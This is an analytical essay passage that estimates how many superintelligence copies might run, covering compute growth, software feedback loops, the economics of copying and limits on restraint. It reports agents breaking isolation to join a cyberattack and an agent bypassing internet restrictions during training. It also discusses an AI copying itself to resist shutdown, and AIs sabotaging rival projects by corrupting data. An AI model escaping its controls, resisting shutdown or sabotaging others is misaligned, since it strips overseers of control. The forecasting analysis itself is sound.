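Superintelligences might help with the next factor of ten. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, doubts that this must lead to a sudden jump. Computers already do calculations for chip designers that no human could do, and the result has been continued growth rather than an explosion. But people still do much of the work when they use these tools, so his examples are weak evidence about a system that could do all of it.

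### Slow growth over a long time

Suppose the sceptics are right and progress becomes very slow. If computing power grew by only 1% a year, it would still increase about 21,000-fold in a thousand years, because

1.01^1,000 ≈ 21,000

In the least favourable case in the previous section's table, each superintelligence draws 51 MW, and the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could support 230 of them. A 21,000-fold increase would support nearly 5 million. Some of that increase would have to come from better efficiency, because otherwise the chips would need almost 70 times the electricity the world generates now.

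For any other growth rate, the number of years needed is ln(increase) / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth per year:

| Growth in computing power | A thousandfold | A millionfold | A billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 6,900 years | 13,800 years | 20,700 years |
| 1% a year | 690 years | 1,390 years | 2,080 years |
| 10% a year | 72 years | 145 years | 217 years |
| 30% a year | 26 years | 53 years | 79 years |

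A millionfold increase takes about 50 years at 30% annual growth and about 1,400 years at 1%. This difference in growth rates doesn't determine whether the increase eventually happens. The pace of progress therefore matters a great deal for how quickly a civilisation could build many superintelligences, and much less for how many it could eventually build.

This depends on compound growth. If each year instead added a fixed 1% of the starting amount, a thousand years would bring only an elevenfold increase. Compound growth also can't last forever. At 1% a year, it would exceed a factor of 10^43 within ten thousand years, and physical limits would stop it well before that.

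Slow growth also leaves more time for something to go wrong. Suppose a civilisation has a 0.1% chance each year of collapsing permanently. It would have a 95% chance of lasting the 53 years that a millionfold increase takes at 30% annual growth, but only a 25% chance of lasting the 1,390 years it takes at 1%. The argument therefore depends more on premise D, that the civilisation lasts and keeps the ability, when progress is slow.

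If progress stopped completely, factories could still keep making the same chips. If they made the 33 million H100-equivalents a year estimated for 2026, and each chip lasted five years, about 165 million would be running at any time. That is enough for around 2.4 million superintelligences if each needs a thousand times the hardware of a human-equivalent worker in 2025, or around 2,400 if each needs a million times that worker's hardware.

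## Growth once superintelligences do the research and the building

The estimates so far are for a civilisation in which people do the research and the building. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at designing software, chips and factories, so the first ones could work on increasing their own number. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops that could drive this: AI improves AI software, AI improves chip technology, and AI produces more chips. The software loop would probably come first, because developers can use a better program almost immediately, while a new factory takes years to build.

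### More copies from better software

In the software feedback loop, AI systems find ways to run AI on less hardware. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, who find further savings. But the savings also get harder to find, and the loop speeds up only if the growing workforce more than makes up for that. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that it could. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

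dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra researchers help, so if λ is 1, doubling them doubles the pace. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting that into the equation and dividing by A gives

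growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. The loop accelerates if r is above 1, keeps a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

For their numbers, Chan and colleagues average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three areas of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace. Nine doublings then take

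4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as it does now. Nine doublings also multiply A by 512. If every gain went into reducing the computing power each copy needs, the same chips could run about 500 times as many copies, so a developer that started with 200 copies would have about 100,000.

Nobody knows r very precisely. The 90% credible intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so values below 1 are plausible in two of them. But a low r does less damage to the claim than one might expect. The table below keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and changes only λ:

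| r | Each doubling takes | Copies on the same chips after 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52% longer than the last | 4 times as many | 86 times | 3,500 times |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 5 times | 690 times | 880,000 times |
| 1 | The same | 6 times | 100 million times | Limits reached first |
| 1.39 | 24% less time | 13 times | Limits reached first | Limits reached first |

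A fading loop slows down but doesn't stop. The difference between an r of 0.4 and an r of 1 matters enormously over ten years but hardly at all in the first year, when even the steady loop has time for fewer than three doublings.

The loop can't go on forever, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1. The room for efficiency gains depends on how much power the first superintelligence needs. One that needed 51 MW could become a million times more efficient and still use as much power as the 51 W digital worker of 2025. If the first one already needed only 51 W, no known system, including the brain, would show that another millionfold gain was possible.

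### How far to trust the equation

A λ of 1.40 is unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses 0.75 for technology in general. With λ at 0.75 and r still at 1.39, nine doublings would take about 24 months instead of 17, so the conclusion still holds.

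A more serious problem is that the data come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains when a developer has a lot of training compute and fairly small ones otherwise. If hardware growth caused some of the past software progress, r would be lower on fixed hardware. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in each area, which could bias the result either way.

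Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop can already sustain itself. They model AI development as a network of links, each with an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the size of the next improvement relative to the first. If a 10% improvement in AI made research 4% more productive, and this made the next AI 3% better, each improvement would be smaller than the last. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own but are getting stronger.

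That result describes companies in which people still do much of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI can't yet design and develop its successor without people, and says that reaching that point is "not inevitable". A superintelligence would contribute far more to research than current AI does, so the finding is better evidence about how soon the first one might arrive than about how quickly others would follow. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for AI that gets better at AI research without getting better at other work. In that case, the loop could produce a huge number of AIs that are excellent at AI research without producing a superintelligence.

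### More copies or better ones

The 500-fold increase in copies assumes that the developer uses every gain to run more copies. If the gains went into capability instead, the systems would be better after 17 months, but their number would not increase. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. The equation is therefore a fairly good model of the number of copies, but a poor one of how intelligent they would become.

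A developer might well prefer more capable systems to a larger number of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with four strong players suggesting options. If research is like that, a few better systems could be worth more than many more of the existing ones.

Even a developer that wanted only more copies might get far fewer than 500 times as many, because the doubling time of 4.5 months is for training efficiency, not running efficiency. When developers divide training compute optimally between a larger model and more data, the two grow in proportion. A model with half the weights then needs about half the data, and so about a quarter of the training compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason in a footnote that training efficiency must therefore rise fourfold to halve the compute needed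 to run a model. On this reasoning, nine doublings of training efficiency would give only 2^4.5, or about 23, times as many copies.

However, Chan and colleagues think running efficiency may be improving faster than training efficiency, since the price of a given level of performance has fallen so steeply. Developers can also train a small model on far more data than is usual for its size, which raises the one-time cost of training but makes every later use cheaper. The factor of 500 is therefore a reasonable central figure for someone who accepts the equation, but 23 would not be surprising.

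### Experiments, parallel work and waiting

If every test of a new idea required a model nearly as large as the largest one, a million superintelligences sharing the same data centre might spend most of their time waiting to run their tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as the relative prices changed. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits progress.

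The two models produced opposite results. In the first, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. Researchers could then replace a lot of computing power, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully, and the loop would accelerate if r were above 1. The second model is based on how many experiments of nearly the largest size a company can afford. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so much. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

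We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They also had to estimate many of the salaries and guess which chips each company was using.

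Better algorithms don't necessarily remove this bottleneck. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also let the developer train a more powerful model on the same chips, and testing ideas for that model takes correspondingly more. However, this applies mainly to a developer trying to build ever better systems. If the aim is only to run an existing superintelligence on less computing power, the experiments don't have to keep up with a more powerful model, so a fixed data centre can run more of them as algorithms improve. The shortage of computing power is therefore a better reason to doubt that systems would keep getting more intelligent than to doubt that there would be very many copies.

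Some research steps also have to happen in order, which limits how much work can be done in parallel. Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026) adds this limit to the standard model. As Epoch AI explains, the standard model implies that returns are high enough for the loop to explode if software quality has grown faster than the research effort that produced it. With a limit on parallel work, such a record is no longer sufficient evidence. An industry's experience of going from hundreds of researchers to thousands may be a poor guide to what a hundred million could do at once.

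MacAskill and Moorhouse, crediting Trammell, show how much the assumed relationship between the number of researchers and the pace of progress could matter. If the number of researchers in all fields rises by a factor of ten million, technological progress in their usual model, with λ at 0.75, at first becomes about 180,000 times as fast. If the pace instead rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, annual progress goes from 1.5% to 19.6%, only 13 times as fast. Neither figure allows for ideas getting harder to find. Running fewer, faster copies would help with the thinking, but would not shorten the wait for experiments and training runs.

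Ord's main concern is this sort of waiting. He calls the time taken by one round of the loop the generation time. In Chan and colleagues' equation, improvements feed back continuously, and doublings keep getting shorter. The ninth takes about two weeks, and by about month 19 there would be infinitely many copies, which Chan and colleagues accept is impossible. Ord shows that if each round takes at least some minimum time, no amount of progress per round can produce infinite growth in a finite time. He expects growth to speed up while the rounds get shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't, and then level off.

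Ord's result is compatible with the claim, because "very many" doesn't require infinity, but a minimum generation time does delay the growth. If each round took at least three months, as a training run can, and no round more than doubled efficiency, the nine doublings would take 29 months instead of 17. A developer can shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training itself more efficient. Ord thinks very short loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it in seconds, would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

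### Growth of 25-fold a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate growth directly from recent trends, counting new hardware as well as better software. In late 2022, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series cost $20 per million tokens. By early 2025, a smaller model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years, or roughly tenfold per year. Meanwhile, the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold per year. Multiplying the two gives

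10 × 2.5 = 25

If capabilities stayed fixed, the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow at least this fast if current trends continue until AI matches human researchers, because developers can also make each worker more capable. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

The calculation counts cheaper chips twice, since they lowered token prices and also helped companies buy more computing power. Computing power gets about 1.35 times cheaper per year by MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure, and removing this from the price trend lowers the total to about 19-fold. Gundlach's group measured a slower, fivefold fall in the cost per task, and using that instead would lower the total to 12.5-fold or less.

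For the decade after AI research effort matches that of humans, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a conservative scenario of fivefold annual growth and an aggressive one of 25-fold. If the number of superintelligences grew at these rates, starting from one, this is how long each target would take:

| Annual growth | A thousand | A million | A billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 12.9 years |
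| 12.5-fold | 2.7 years | 5.5 years | 8.2 years |
| 25-fold | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 6.4 years |

At any of these rates, going from one copy to a thousand would take more than a year. Reaching a million would take ten years or less, provided that the trends continue and the gains are used to run more copies.

### Factories that build factories

Hardware eventually limits what software can do, and adding hardware requires more chip factories and power stations. People currently have to build and operate these, so doubling the number of machines without adding workers would produce much less than twice the output. If robots could do the workers' jobs, an economy could double its machines and robots together, and the larger economy could then double them again. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion.

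Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, divides this transformation into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines build more machines without them, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. The podcast also argues that self-improvement is more likely in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that building a second factory of the same design doubles output without a new idea, whereas improving software requires one.

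Estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow vary a great deal:

| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that take two years to build their own equivalent, with three quarters of them doing so | 2.5 years | 16-fold |
| Data on existing American industry | About 1 year | 1,000-fold |
| Robots that pay for themselves | About 6 months | A millionfold |
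| Living things, such as fruit flies | Under a week | Limits reached first |

The second row comes from Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), and the others come from MacAskill and Moorhouse. Forethought's podcast also discusses a case for weekly doublings.

The two-year figure is the easiest to defend because companies already build at similar speeds. Power stations and advanced factories take one to three years to build, not counting permits, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. Binder's figure assumes a fully automated economy, so it doesn't include the time needed to automate it.

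How quickly a robot pays for itself depends on wages and on how fast it works. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that it works almost around the clock, doing the hours of five workers who each earn $50,000 a year, so its work is worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, repairs and other costs, it pays for itself in a little over five months. If it worked at half a person's speed, and competition from other robots halved the wage, its work would be worth only $62,500 a year, and it would take two years and eight months to pay for itself.

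In 2025, robots were nowhere near good enough to do the building. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their dexterity in unfamiliar settings to that of an extremely drunk person. They put production at perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, so reaching a billion a year would take almost 17 doublings. At one doubling per year, production would reach that level in the 2040s. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling of total production, as they did for solar panels, a robot that cost $100,000 at the start would then cost about $2,500.

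Fruit flies show that a machine with a brain, sensors and moving parts can copy itself in days, but they live on food that other organisms have made. A factory has to start with ore and sand, and one that runs AI has to produce advanced chips, which are among the hardest things anyone makes. Ord estimates that each cycle of designing a successor to ASML's lithography technology takes decades. The number of AI copies depends on the supply of chips, so general industry could double every year and add few copies if chip factories couldn't keep up.

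Energy would not run out soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight that falls on 2% of the oceans, an area almost as large as Australia, would supply a hundred times the energy the world uses now. The solar panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as all known and expected deposits contain. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more than that, but extracting 20 billion tonnes from average rock would mean processing over 300 trillion tonnes of it. Builders would more likely look for designs that use less copper.

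### After one, ten and a hundred years

In the first year, better software would multiply the number of copies by about 4 to 13, for r between 0.4 and 1.39, and new chips from existing factories would multiply it by about another 2.5, for a combined factor of 10 to 32. A developer whose hardware could run only one superintelligence at first would have a few dozen at most. One that started with 200 copies would have 2,000 to 6,500, and one that started with 200,000 would have 2 million to 6.5 million. Automated construction would add almost nothing that year, because even a quickly built factory takes most of a year to finish. Superintelligences might increase the output of existing factories, but a billion copies within a year is very unlikely unless the initial hardware can already run tens of millions.

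Over ten years, software makes a much larger difference. If spending on chips stays flat, hardware grows 27-fold over the decade, as estimated earlier. With r at only 0.4, software contributes another factor of 86, so a single copy becomes about 2,300. With r at 0.7, it becomes about 18,000. With r at 1, it could become a million, because the software would need only about 15 doublings, which would take less than six years, if it had that much room to improve. Robots would add to this if they arrived early enough. If automated chip factories and power stations began to double in the fifth year, they would multiply the hardware by another 4 by the tenth year at one doubling every 2.5 years, or by 32 at one doubling a year.

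Even a slow industrial explosion could increase the world's electricity supply a hundredfold within a century. That takes fewer than seven doublings, or less than 70 years at one doubling per decade. At 51 MW per superintelligence, the larger supply could run about 7 million of them. Running a billion would require each to use 1/140 as much power. A software loop with r at 0.4 would more than achieve this, since it would cut the power each one needs 3,500-fold over the century.

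## Whether anyone would choose to run very many

The growth estimates so far rely on premise C, that somebody wants each extra copy and nobody stops it from running. No matter how cheap copies become, the premise fails if their owners have no use for more, the systems resist copying, or a government bans copying and can enforce the ban.

### When another copy pays for itself

A company will normally run another copy if the copy earns more than it costs. How many copies it runs depends on how fast the value of the work falls as more of it gets done.

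Suppose a million people do some kind of work for $200 a day each, and a copy can do one person's share for $10, the price of ten million tokens at $1 per million. Customers usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant and competition pushes the price down to the running cost, then

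copies = 1,000,000 × (200 / running cost)^ε

| ε | Copies at $10 a day | Copies at $1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 million | 14 million |
| 1 | 20 million | 200 million |
| 2 | 400 million | 40 billion |

The economist Robin Hanson examines the competitive case in *The Age of Em* (2016). His "ems" are software emulations of particular human brains. Anyone with a brain scan and enough hardware could start another worker, so the labour supply would not depend on births. Hanson concludes that copying would continue until an em's wage fell to about the cost of running it. The population would reach billions and perhaps trillions, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people.

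This result assumes that many owners compete and that no law or cartel sets a minimum wage or limits the number of copies. It also assumes that some ems will work for almost nothing beyond their running costs, though a few willing ones are enough because their owners can copy them. A huge population also depends on demand. The wage falls to the running cost in every row of the table, but with ε at 0.5, a twentyfold fall in price creates only 4.5 times as many jobs.

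Competition affects the number of copies less than one might expect. A company with no rivals would stop earlier, because each extra copy lowers the price it can charge for the others. With ε at 2, its most profitable price is twice the running cost. If a copy cost $10 a day to run, the company would charge $20 and run 100 million copies, compared with 400 million under competition. It would do best to charge just under the human wage and run about a million copies only if ε were 1 or lower.

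If chips were scarce, competition to run copies would raise the rent on hardware until the cost of running a copy matched what the last one earned. More of the money would go to the hardware's owners, and copying would stop at the number the chips could support.

A company or an army that fears falling behind a rival might also add AI researchers whose work doesn't pay for itself. And an AI system that controlled its own resources might copy itself, since more copies could do more to achieve its goals and would be harder to shut down.

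### Shiller's forecast from demand and hardware

Hanson's argument explains why copying might continue but doesn't give dates. Shiller uses two methods to forecast the number of digital minds, which need not be superintelligent.

The demand method covers possible uses including virtual friends, robot pets, office workers, military drones and simulated people who live in virtual worlds. For each, Shiller guesses when the first workable product will appear, how many customers it could have and how many of them will adopt it. The hardware method multiplies the world's computing power by the share that goes to digital minds, then divides by what one mind needs.

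| Year | Demand method, median | Hardware method, moderate scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 60,000 to 400 million |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 3 million to 20 billion |

In the moderate scenario, computing power per dollar doubles three times in eight years and once more in the following five, while chip production capacity rises tenfold by 2032. By 2050 the world's AI chips can do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s. The low end of each range assumes that digital minds get 0.01% of the computing power and that each needs as much as a human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. The high end assumes that they get 0.1% and that each needs only as much as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023.

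Shiller thinks hardware is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds. If demand exceeded supply, buyers would pay for more chips, use existing ones more or give digital minds a larger share of them. He expects the number to depend more on whether people want digital minds and feel comfortable with them. He stresses that his figures rest on educated guesses, and they could be far too low or too high.

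A superintelligence would need more computing power than a brain, so the same hardware could run fewer of them. If each one needed 100 times as much, 0.1% of the chips in the moderate scenario could run about 325,000 superintelligences in 2050, and 10% could run 32 million.

The demand estimate is harder to adapt because its median consists mostly of social systems, such as friends, assistants and game characters, and few people need a superintelligence for company. These systems would also be switched off most of the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week. If all 1.3 billion digital minds were active for that long, only about 48 million would be running at any moment.

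Workers and researchers add little to Shiller's median because he isn't sure that they would have enough personality or independence to count as digital minds. A system could lack both and still be superintelligent. In scenarios where workers and researchers do count, they can be extremely numerous, which helps to raise his average for 2050 to 12 billion. People have limited time for conversation, but Shiller thinks that mathematics and biochemistry might use almost unlimited computing power. His median may therefore be a poor guide to how many superintelligences people would want.

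### What experts expect after the first digital mind

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The group included 18 researchers who work on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

In this survey a digital mind is a computer system that has subjective experience and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. It need not be superintelligent either. The participants estimated how long after the first one the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of various numbers of people:

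| Humans matched | Median | Average, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 1 year | 13 years |
| A million | 2 years | 33 years |
| A billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| A trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The averages are so much higher because a few participants expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years. Welfare capacity also differs from a count of minds, since some minds could have far more at stake than a person. But most participants doubted that such minds would contribute much of the total within ten years, so the medians are probably closer to a count than they would otherwise be.

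Participants who expected fast growth argued that the hardware used to create one digital mind could run many, that companies would find them useful, and that governments were unlikely to coordinate well enough in time to prevent their spread. Some thought people might create large happy populations for ethical reasons. Those who expected slow growth mentioned bans, limits on production, monitoring requirements, weak demand, and shortages of capital and energy. Society might also pause if it realised it had been creating minds unknowingly.

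The hardware figures give a rough check on the medians. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, a billion minds need 10^24 FLOP/s. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 could do about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and the flat-spending estimate for 2036 is 1.4 × 10^24. That would be just enough to run a billion minds without better software, if nobody used the chips for anything else.

A trillion would need 10^27 FLOP/s. The survey includes an argument that this much computing power might be available early, because the computing power used in training was growing 4.6-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, or about 14-fold together. The 4.6-fold figure partly reflects developers taking a larger share of the world's chips. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year instead, the combined rate is 7.5-fold, which would still close the gap from 2025 in under six years if it lasted.

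The survey's medians are probably too short, for two reasons. Caviola and Saad recruited through networks of people who already take digital minds seriously. They also told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and digital minds are likely to be easy to make in a world where that happens.

### One system in charge

Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a single decision-making authority that nobody in its domain can effectively challenge. It could be a world government or one very powerful AI. A singleton would have no rivals, so it would not face the competitive pressure Hanson describes. It might put all its hardware into one enormous mind, a possibility Bostrom acknowledged in 2003, or it might not want much computing power.

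But a single authority can run any number of copies. If it wanted to design medicines, manage factories and explore mathematics, it would probably divide the work among many processes, as large companies do. Ten million running copies might still count as one superintelligence if we count lasting individuals. The singleton argument refutes the claim about copies only if the authority strongly prefers one large mind or has modest aims.

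### Whether an AI would fear its own copies

The systems themselves might choose not to build more capable successors. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to build one would have the same reason to worry about it that people have. Nobody knows how to ensure that a more capable system shares its maker's goals, and a successor with different goals could take its maker's resources or destroy its maker. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes a similar argument.

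Training the successor on the same objective doesn't solve the problem, because a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

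He expects AI systems to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later be able to make a successor safe. He notes that most people can understand the danger, but only a few can advance AI, and nobody has solved the problem of giving it the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level if the AIs have any say.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. This doesn't answer Salib, who agrees that more intelligence would be useful but questions whether the improved system would use it for the same ends. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* adds that AIs would work hard to keep their goals intact and could pass some of that problem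 on to smarter successors that cared about it just as much. Passing it on helps only once the first successor has the right goals.

Copying is different because an exact copy has the same weights, but Salib still sees two risks. First, large groups often behave in ways that their members didn't intend, as companies and governments do. Second, the AI's goal might refer to the AI itself. If its goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, then a copy's goal is to maximise the metal that *the copy* bends, and the two compete for metal. Salib thinks goals like this are the likely default, because training rewards a system for what it does, not for what others do.

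Current training methods make that less clear. A developer runs many attempts at once and uses the results to adjust one shared set of weights, so success in one attempt changes all later copies. Salib himself noted in 2024 that exact copies might cooperate unusually well, since each could predict the other's plans from its own. The 2026 paper on counting AIs, which he co-wrote, cites evidence that some models extend their self-interest to copies. A cautious AI could also give its copies short tasks and delete them afterwards, leaving little time for their interests to diverge.

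Fear of successors could even increase the number of copies. If an AI obtained more hardware but thought a smarter system too dangerous to build, the obvious alternative would be to run more copies of itself. Salib's argument therefore applies much more to smarter successors than to copies. And in the first years, the company that owned the hardware would probably decide, rather than the AI.

### When ordinary models are good enough

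Few jobs may need a superintelligence. Shiller describes a future in which a fairly small number of systems make the decisions and manage huge numbers of specialised tools. If a superintelligence costs a thousand times as much to run as an ordinary digital worker, using it to answer routine email would waste money. A civilisation might then run billions of AI programs but only thousands of superintelligences.

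Research could also reach a point where extra copies add little. If progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, the hundredth copy adds about a hundredth as much as the first. The owner stops when

number of copies = value of the first copy / cost of running one

Suppose the first copy is worth $10 million a day, the nth is worth 1/n as much, and each costs $10,000 a day to run. The owner would stop at a thousand copies. If the running cost fell to $10 a day, the owner would stop at a million. Diminishing returns therefore limit the number of copies, but the limit rises as copies get cheaper. The number would stay small only if extra copies became worthless, as they might if the remaining work consisted of waiting for experiments.

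### What developers did in 2026

Developers already run their best models in large numbers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models handled 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. At 50 tokens per second each, that would keep more than 4 million copies busy at once. Most were probably answering ordinary customers, but developers also run groups of agents for their own purposes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) describes an OpenAI cybersecurity test with about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the software company Hugging Face.

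That July attack was one reason OpenAI became more cautious. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

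Later in September, an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training, and the company responded with a broader pause (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). This pause is the most relevant case for premise C because it applied to running the most capable models with tools as well as to training them. Reuters (2026) then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

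So a leading developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety, and can limit what its models do even after building them. But these measures didn't cap the number of copies of models already on sale, or stop new releases for long. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the report about GPT-6.1, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 already scored higher. The pauses may not explain that lead, since Anthropic had paused some of its own work that summer, but a company that holds back can't count on its rivals to wait.

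### Whether one defector is enough

Someone who accepts all these reasons for restraint can still argue that restraint won't last. The number of superintelligences stays small only if every actor able to run many holds back at all times, so a single actor that stops is enough to make it large.

If n actors each have a probability p of defecting in any year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody defects in T years is (1 − p)^(n × T). With p at 1%:

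| Actors able to run very many | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

Restraint by ten actors is thus likely to hold for a year but almost certain to fail within a century.

The table's weak point is the assumption that actors decide independently and that their chance of defecting stays the same. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nuclear-armed states have had them for a combined total of about 500 years. If each state had a 1% chance of using one in any year, the chance of no use over that time would have been less than 1%. The states held back partly because they feared retaliation. A ban on running superintelligences could also last longer than the table suggests if defectors expected swift punishment. But the temptation to defect would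 be greater than with nuclear weapons, because running more copies can make money every day.

A single defector also needs enough hardware. At 51 W each, a thousand copies would use 51 kW, about as much as 40 American homes. Inspectors could easily miss that, so one determined company could break a limit of a few hundred copies. A billion copies would use nearly as much power as all the world's data centres did in 2025, and so would a million at 51 kW each. Nobody could secretly run a billion unless each one needed far less than 51 W.

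This suggests that a law or treaty should limit hardware, because inspectors can find hardware more easily than they can count running programs. Nearly all of the present supply chain runs through TSMC and ASML, which would make a limit easier to enforce. No such treaty exists. A fixed limit on hardware would weaken as software improved. Even with returns to research effort of only 0.4, the permitted chips could run 86 times as many copies after ten years, so the limit would have to keep falling or cover software research too.

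The most direct answer to the asymmetry argument would be an authority strong enough to enforce the limit. Other actors wouldn't have to choose restraint, because the authority could find their data centres and shut them down. Salib suggests this could begin with the first AIs able to improve themselves. There might be only a handful of them, which would make cooperation easier for them than for dozens of human laboratories. They could then sabotage attempts to build rivals, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code.

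The first developer might instead use its lead to stop everyone else, which AI safety researchers call a pivotal act. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first human-level AIs probably won't do this, and will probably take orders from the people running the projects. If several projects reached that point at about the same time, their owners would compete with each other, as in Hanson's scenario.

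An authority enforcing a limit would need to keep its power and its policy for as long as the limit was meant to last. It counts as a single actor in the table, so a 1% chance of failing each year would give it a 37% chance of lasting a century. It could improve those odds by using superintelligences to look for violations, but watching every chip factory and data centre might take a great many copies. The authority could run a million copies itself while preventing everyone else from running any.

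## Physical limits over long timescales and the lack of visible alien computing

Over centuries, today's shortages of memory chips and gas turbines stop mattering. The number of copies then depends on how much energy each one must use, how much energy a civilisation can collect, and whether the civilisation lasts and keeps the ability to build them (premise D). Other civilisations may have reached this point long ago, and if they filled their surroundings with computers, our telescopes should be able to detect the heat.

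### The least energy an operation can take

An H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP for each joule of energy at 16-bit precision. (A joule is one watt for one second.) Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how much better chips can get while they use the present type of transistor circuit, which engineers call CMOS. They add up two costs:

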